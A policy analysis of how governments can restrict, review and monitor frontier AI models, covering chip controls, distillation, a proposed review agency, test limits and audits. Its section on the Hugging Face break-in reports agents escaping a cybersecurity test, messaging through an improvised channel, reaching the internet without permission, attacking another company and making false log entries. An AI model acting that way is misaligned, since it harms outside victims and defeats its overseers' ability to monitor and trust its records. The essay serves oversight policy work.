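This approach lets defenders start work before the public gets access, but it favours organisations that a developer already knows. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* says that Europe missed early access to Mythos partly because a release there could expose Anthropic to fines of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and partly because Washington no longer fully trusts its allies. A town's water utility may have nobody who knows how to apply. Vetting more organisations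 need not be very expensive. If each application took two hours to check, ten full-time reviewers could vet about 10,000 hospitals and utilities in a year.

**Rented chips.** American rules had long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use the same chips in data centres outside the country. On 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance that selling such chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad requires a licence, though firms could keep running the ones they had already bought, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). The guidance dealt with sales, but the United States could also limit renting by requiring a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

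Because such a licence attaches to the chips, the government does not have to argue, as it did with Fable 5, that remote use is itself an export. The effect could be large. Suppose that losing its rented chips makes a Chinese developer release a major model every year instead of every six months. The average age of its newest model would then rise from three months to six. The rule would add about three months to the developer's average lag, or more if the models also improved less.

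The rule would help the United States compete with China but do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal needs far less computing power to run an existing model than a company needs to train a new one. It would also slow a Chinese developer's work on medicine or translation as much as its work on hacking.

Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models, which means copying their abilities by questioning them systematically. A developer can respond by limiting how much each customer may ask, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. Suppose that a copier needs ten million answers and that each account can collect 1,000 a day. If the developer closes each account after ten days, the copier needs 1,000 accounts. If it closes them after one day, the copier needs 10,000, each with a payment method and a plausible identity. Faster detection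 therefore makes copying more expensive, but it doesn't make it impossible.

Such answers may not satisfy officials. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to ask about distillation, jailbreaks and theft in turn, and to reject assurances that such attempts would be slow or unlikely to succeed. Each round of questions would then lead to tighter access. Monitoring also burdens customers. Anthropic already keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has real costs for its business. None of this protects an open-weight model, because anyone trying to copy it can query it privately as often as they like.

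### Rasser's review agency

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, calls on Congress to replace improvised responses with an agency built around CAISI. The agency would normally review models for up to 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If an acute threat were alleged, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse without an independently validated finding, and courts could review it.

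The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to misuse | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging |
| High-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required repairs |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order and classified review |

Rasser's 72-hour emergency review would check only one claim against tests already on file. That is very little time to judge a whole model, but the June case suggests that it can be enough for this narrower check. The most useful test in that case was whether older models could do the same thing, and an agency that already had those models could probably have run it over a weekend. If Anthropic's evidence is right, Fable 5 would have needed a repair, and its users would have kept the service.

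The main objection is that AI companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown without independent checks. Kessler disputes that account of what caused the shutdown. Even if Rasser is right, an agency might be no less exposed, because a company that helps write its tests can influence every later decision, not just one, as a phone call can.

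Rasser proposes fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, competing outside evaluators, limits on moving between the agency and industry, and funding from Congress instead of fees. These measures would help guard against political pressure and favours, but would do less to reduce governments' dependence on AI companies for expertise. This summer, OpenAI and Anthropic offered technical staff to work alongside the government's testers. CAISI has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. Without funding near that level, the agency would have to rely on the judgment of the companies it evaluates.

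Rasser also hopes that allies would recognise the agency's reviews, which would spare companies a separate test in each country. Allies have reason to want this, since they mostly use American models and cannot examine them as closely. But they would still depend on Washington's good faith unless Congress also limited the older powers. If the Commerce Department could still send "is informed" letters, officials could use them to bypass the agency's review.

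### Choosing a measure under uncertainty

When nobody yet knows whether a capability matters, a good restriction is easy to reverse and lets officials learn about the capability while it is in force. Review before release does well on both counts. GPT-5.6 went from preview to approval in 12 days, and the review interrupted nobody's work because no customer had yet built anything on the model. The June order lasted only six days longer but cut people off in the middle of their projects. The criteria for a review should be public, and the review should have a fixed end date, after which the company may release the model unless testers have found a specific problem. Reviews should also cover American open-weight models before their weights are public.

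Vetted access suits a capability already shown to be somewhat dangerous, such as writing exploits. It works best when it restricts only that capability and leaves the rest of the model available, as Anthropic tried to do by selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately. The list of approved users should grow by default, or a precaution meant to be temporary will permanently favor large firms.

Measures against distillation are worth taking whichever capability turns out to matter, because they protect a developer's whole lead. Strict identity checks for every customer, though, would go too far on present evidence. The effect of chip controls also doesn't depend on which capability matters, which makes them useful to a government that wants to slow a rival state in general. But one uncertain capability is not enough to justify them, and they work too slowly to contain a model that is already being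 sold.

Withdrawing a model from use should require proof of an acute threat and a simple comparison with the models that would remain available. If those models can do the same harm, the withdrawal mostly hurts honest users.

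## What can governments monitor, and what do they miss?

Officials can compare a suspect model with the alternatives only if they already know what each can do. They also need to know who uses the models and for what. Monitoring capacity is a government's ability to learn these things in time to act. It depends on five sources of information, most of which are held by private companies.

| Source | What it reveals | Who holds it | How governments get it | What it misses |
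|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Skills under test conditions | Developers, government institutes, outside testers | Voluntary agreements in the US; compulsory assessment in China; anyone can test open weights | Later gains from tools, computing time and private data |
| Compute and chip records | Who could train or run large models | Chip makers, data centres, export officials | Export licences | What the chips are doing; efficient training |
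| Usage data | Who uses a model, and for what | Developers and cloud companies | Mostly the company's choice; court orders in particular cases | Open models on private computers |
| Incident reports | Failures that testers did not imagine | Developers and victims | Mostly voluntary in the US; the EU code requires monitoring after release | Incidents that the company overlooks or keeps quiet |
| Disclosure of internal deployment | Capabilities before release | Developers | Voluntary | Companies that say nothing |

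The US government's access to AI developers depends largely on the developers' goodwill. When the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, it told the new centre to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, warns that this arrangement already faces hurdles and will probably be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness.

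China's government can compel developers to disclose much more. Remler describes a central registry of AI products offered to the public, whose developers must supply documentation and pass a security assessment before deployment. Officials can also demand training data and model parameters. But the same rules require models to "reflect socialist core values", and Remler regards the system as an instrument of political control. Outsiders learn little from it. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released safety tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, so a foreign government can learn that some Chinese models are risky but often not which ones.

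### Why tests understate what users will get

A test before release measures what the testers can get out of a model with the tools, time and data they have. Users may later get more. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements "non-model gains" because they do not come from a better underlying model. One of the writers is Allan Dafoe, who helped devise the test for strategic assets. The paper describes three kinds that already occur:

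- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power when the model is in use. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while it worked.
- **Systems gain** comes from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep found an unknown software flaw after engineers gave a language model a code browser and a debugger.
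- **Asset gain** comes from something the developer and testers do not have, such as classified data or special hardware. In earlier research that the paper cites, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

A small calculation shows how inference gain can mislead a tester. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

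*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding each time it attempts a task. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 5 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and will probably report that it cannot do the task. A user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance, but must be able to recognise the success, which is easy with a working exploit and hard with an intelligence assessment. These percentages hold only if attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, and there are some tasks the model would fail every time.

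The tester could also make 1,000 attempts at a task, but not at every task. One long simulated attack costs AISI about $85, so 1,000 attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost $4.25 million per model, about a seventh of all the money CAISI has received since 2024.

Asset gain is the hardest to test for. A foreign intelligence service could combine an ordinary open-weight model with its own secret collection of software flaws, and nobody outside that service could reproduce the result. But only a few organisations own such assets, while good supporting software can spread to everyone once its design is public.

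Critics can reply that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier, so, they argue, a government that monitors those models will see most of what matters. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that even if the limit is fixed, more people can reach dangerous capabilities below it. That seems right, and the jump in GPT-6 Astra's score with a different harness suggests that the limit can move too. Most of Goemans's group works for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility passed to the firms that build products on its models, but the group's technical point does not depend on who is responsible.

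They suggest that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. Testers might report, for example, that a criminal with $10,000 and a month would probably fail at a task but that a state with $1 million would probably succeed. They also want developers to repeat their tests after release whenever someone finds a better way to use a model.

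### How late are the assessments?

In June 2026, Remler found that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese AI models. The assessments appeared weeks or months after the models' release, and after the testers had finished their technical work. He recommends that the department publish future ones within 72 hours of a model's release.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had added entries on three more Chinese models by early December. These assessments came faster. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days.

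The quicker assessment covered less. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on cyber skills and based their overall estimate on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. They updated the results on 12 August. Remler's 72 hours would leave even less time, but that is reasonable for a first look at the most urgent skills if a fuller report follows.

Delay matters because the frontier keeps moving. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles at a steady rate, then over any delay it grows by

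*growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)*

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every five months, a report on a leading model that appears six months late reaches officials when the newest models can complete tasks about 2.3 times as long (2^(6/5)). The table also uses METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the slower figure of about seven months that IFP gives.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
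|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.02 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 22 days | 1.15 times | 1.1 times | 1.07 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.3 times | 3.3 times |

The difference between three days and three weeks is small by this measure. It matters more for an open-weight model, because an early warning can come before the weights are released, as it did with Kimi K3.

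CAISI may struggle to keep up this pace. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

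NIST still publishes some work, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the newest Chinese model on its list came out in August. Moving testers closer to the White House may help officials act on their findings sooner, though it could also make the testers slower to publish a result that embarrasses the president. That delay would affect hospitals and allied governments, which can use only the findings they are allowed to see.

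### Chips and customers

Chips are easier to count than skills. Manufacturers know whom they sell to, and export officials see every application for a licence. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department issued a rule in November 2026 requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Besides restricting those companies, the rule should give officials a record of who wants to serve them.

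Governments can learn little from chip sales records about how the chips are used. A large cluster could train a model, or run thousands of agents for a bank or a group of hackers, and the sales records would look the same. The records also wouldn't show that a developer had found a better training method and needed fewer chips. American developers no longer have to report large training runs under the 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded.

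Usage data is more informative because it shows what people do with a model. Anthropic used this kind of data to find the Chinese state-sponsored campaign it disclosed in November 2025. A government usually learns about such cases only if the company decides to share them, though investigators can seek a court order for a particular account.

Goemans and colleagues consider three ways for cloud companies to look for misuse: checking customers' identities, scanning some of what customers do, and watching for unusual bursts of computing. But critics consider identity checks incompatible with some privacy rules, scanning may be neither legal nor affordable at the necessary scale, and bursts of computing may be too common to stand out.

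The scanning problem is worse when crimes are rare, because most of the customers flagged are innocent. Suppose that 100 of a cloud company's million customers are preparing attacks, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 95 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. Now suppose the company investigates only flagged customers who also show a burst of computing, which 80 percent of attackers do but only 2 percent of others. If the two signals are independent, 76 attackers and about 200 innocent customers remain. Combining signals, as Goemans and colleagues propose, would spare about 9,800 innocent customers from investigation in this example, but it would miss 19 more attackers. Neither approach would detect someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

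### The Hugging Face break-in

Developers can also miss what their own models do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company understood them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages through an improvised channel, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service and let the tests resume, but its leaders did not know about the channel or understand its significance. By 11 July agents had broken into Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and it connected its own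 agents to the attack the next day, four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need almost 15 working weeks to read all the messages and files. OpenAI has since put more computing power into automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning.

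A law requiring companies to report known incidents would have produced no reports in May, because nobody in charge recognised the incident. It might have helped in early July if it had covered the outage. Reporting rules should therefore cover unexplained events, such as agents reaching systems they should not, as well as proven harm.

The outside investigation also had limits. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the records. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier signs and the later intrusion into its own research computers, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report marks.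 It also admits that it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders when it made some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

Agents also made small false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. A regulator that relies on a company's logs therefore needs copies that the agents cannot alter.

The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. Goemans and colleagues note that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep monitoring models after release. That monitoring would not have caught agents that escaped during a test.

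### Models that never leave the company

The agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates in *Under the Radar* that in early 2026 the best models inside leading companies were about two months ahead of those the public knew about. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, that lead would let them complete tasks about a third longer. The gap can be wider for particular models. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

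Executive Order 14409 provides for early access to models that a company plans to release, but it does not make clear whether officials may test a model still under development. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research could stay outside the process. The government may know nothing about a developer that has never released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

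The institute proposes three remedies. The administration could interpret the existing voluntary process as covering internal models, the president could require companies to give agencies access to these models, or companies could send periodic reports, perhaps monthly. The reports would cover test scores, the computing power devoted to internal use, and known weaknesses.

Monthly reports are the best place to begin. They would tell officials when to ask for access without giving several agencies a copy of every new model, since each extra copy would be another that could be stolen. The institute's proposed reporting threshold needs work, though, because it would cover any system that at least matches the company's previous best on the government's classified cyber tests. A developer that improved its model every week might have to make 52 disclosures a year, most of them trivial, and a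 small company far behind the frontier would have to report as often as OpenAI. Requiring a report only when a model reaches a fixed skill level and beats the company's previous best by a minimum amount would avoid both problems.

The institute also argues that foreign employees, especially Chinese nationals, make internal models riskier. Espionage is a danger, but nationality is a poor way to identify a spy, and foreign researchers do much of the work on safeguards. Limiting who can copy the weights and recording how the weights are used would apply to disloyal employees of any nationality.

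### RAND's indicators

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, suggest that governments track five areas:

- **Reasoning:** performance on unfamiliar problems that a model cannot solve from memory.
- **AI research:** how much of it AI systems do, and whether they contribute new directions.
- **Economic use:** effects on productivity, and whether organisations go beyond trials.
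- **Compute investment:** the cost of training, and whether more spending still buys more capability.
- **Sensitive capabilities:** performance on cyber, biological and autonomous tasks that matter for national security.

Such a list can also become outdated quickly. Early in 2026 the study described models as having "limited ability to execute complex operational tasks autonomously", but in April Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if progress is rapid, and recommend tracking several imperfect measures in near real time.

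They advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. Models have passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little after any of them. People also disagree about what a threshold means once a model reaches it. Their advice conflicts with Xavier's proposal to attach restrictions to test results in advance, but a government can use part of each. A threshold could automatically start a review with a deadline, and officials could then choose the response.

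RAND's examples of reasons to reconsider policy would suit such a system. They include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In November, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about one working week, with a modest success rate. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach two weeks around March 2027 at the same success rate. That would give governments only a few months to prepare for the first trigger.

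Officials can follow published tests and spending, but they cannot see how much of AI research is automated. Sarma and colleagues say developers are best placed to measure this, but each may hesitate to share a figure that could attract regulators or help competitors. They suggest common voluntary standards or information-sharing arranged with the government's help. If every leading company reported at the same time and in the same form, no company would draw attention to itself by disclosing its figure.

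### Disclosure, verification and audits

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants more of this information made public. It asks companies to publish what they know about the automation of AI research, and asks Congress to pass laws on how companies manage the risks of that automation, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could report problems that tests cannot reveal. For example, an engineer who saw the warning signs in May could have told an outside body if managers ignored them. Egan and colleagues also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case the voluntary system fails.

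IFP's proposals on compute are more ambitious. They concern verification technology, which would let an outsider confirm a claim about a data centre without reading its customers' data or copying its models. For instance, a company might prove that its chips had not carried out a large training run. IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium to develop the technology, set up hardware test sites and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends prizes and government research programmes.

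These are sensible investments because rival governments are unlikely to accept limits they cannot check. But they will not help officials this winter, since the technology still needs prototypes. Even a perfect system would verify only declared data centres. IFP therefore also asks intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without cooperation. Such methods would probably detect a large new building more easily than a few thousand chips scattered among ordinary servers.

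Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. METR's work at OpenAI suggests that an auditor should choose the period it examines and the questions it asks, keep its access after a critical report, and decide with the government, not with the company alone, what must stay secret. Its pay should not depend on whether it is invited back. Auditors would also need enough staff to read a fair sample of the records themselves, because an AI model reviewing the behaviour of a closely related model may share its blind spots.

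### How much should a government see?

More information would also give officials more power to misuse. Conversations with a model can reveal a person's illness or a journalist's source. A government with routine access to them could use them to identify its critics without a judge's approval. For most purposes, governments need only totals, such as how many customers use agents to search for software flaws and how fast that number is growing. Officials who want to read one person's conversations should have to get a court order.

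After the June shutdown, a developer might well be afraid to tell the Commerce Department about a weakness in its safeguards. Congress could reduce that fear by promising that a prompt and honest report will not by itself lead to a penalty, while leaving officials free to act on any danger it reveals. It could also keep the people who test models separate from those who buy them, so that a contract dispute like the Pentagon's does not affect a safety finding. IFP's criteria for new policies similarly include avoiding a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

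Secrecy creates a different risk, because Congress cannot tell whether a safety measure works, or whether officials apply it fairly, if it knows nothing about it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while members of Congress attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is necessary, since details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. The assessment of Kimi K3 offers a reasonable compromise because it gave the public the model's scores and the limits of the tests without explaining how to carry out an attack.

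### Signs that an unlisted capability is becoming strategic

A list of dangerous capabilities focuses officials on skills they already fear. To notice others, they could watch for the five changes that can make an ordinary skill important to national security.

| Change | Warning sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Success on whole jobs rises sharply in private tests, especially with extra computing time | Repeated model tests |
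| Scale | Customers run thousands of agents on work that a shortage of experts used to limit | Totals from usage data |
| Tools | An unchanged model does much better with new software around it | Tests after release |
| Authority | Operators remove approval steps and stop practising the work by hand | Questions to utilities, banks and ministries |
| Access | An open model matches a skill that few had, or many services come to rely on one supplier | Tests of open models; purchasing records |

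The five sources of information barely cover how much authority AI systems have. A developer may know that a power company uses its agent without knowing whether an engineer approves each change, and testing the model cannot reveal this. The government would have to ask the power company. It could use a short annual form to ask which model the company uses, what the model may do without approval, how long staff could keep the service running without it, and when they last tried. Many regulators already collect information from such companies, so this form would be one of the cheapest additions to a country's monitoring.

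Developers' behaviour can be another sign. A company that suddenly withholds a type of result, or hurries to protect its systems, may know something that officials do not.

Any of these signs can be a false alarm, but when the remedy is slow, one strong sign is enough to justify a closer look, though not a restriction. In the case of encryption, Anthropic's improved attack on HAWK was public in July 2026. The other clear sign, that Anthropic and OpenAI were rushing to replace their own encryption, became public only in December. A government that waited for both signs before acting would have lost about five months of a migration that can take years.
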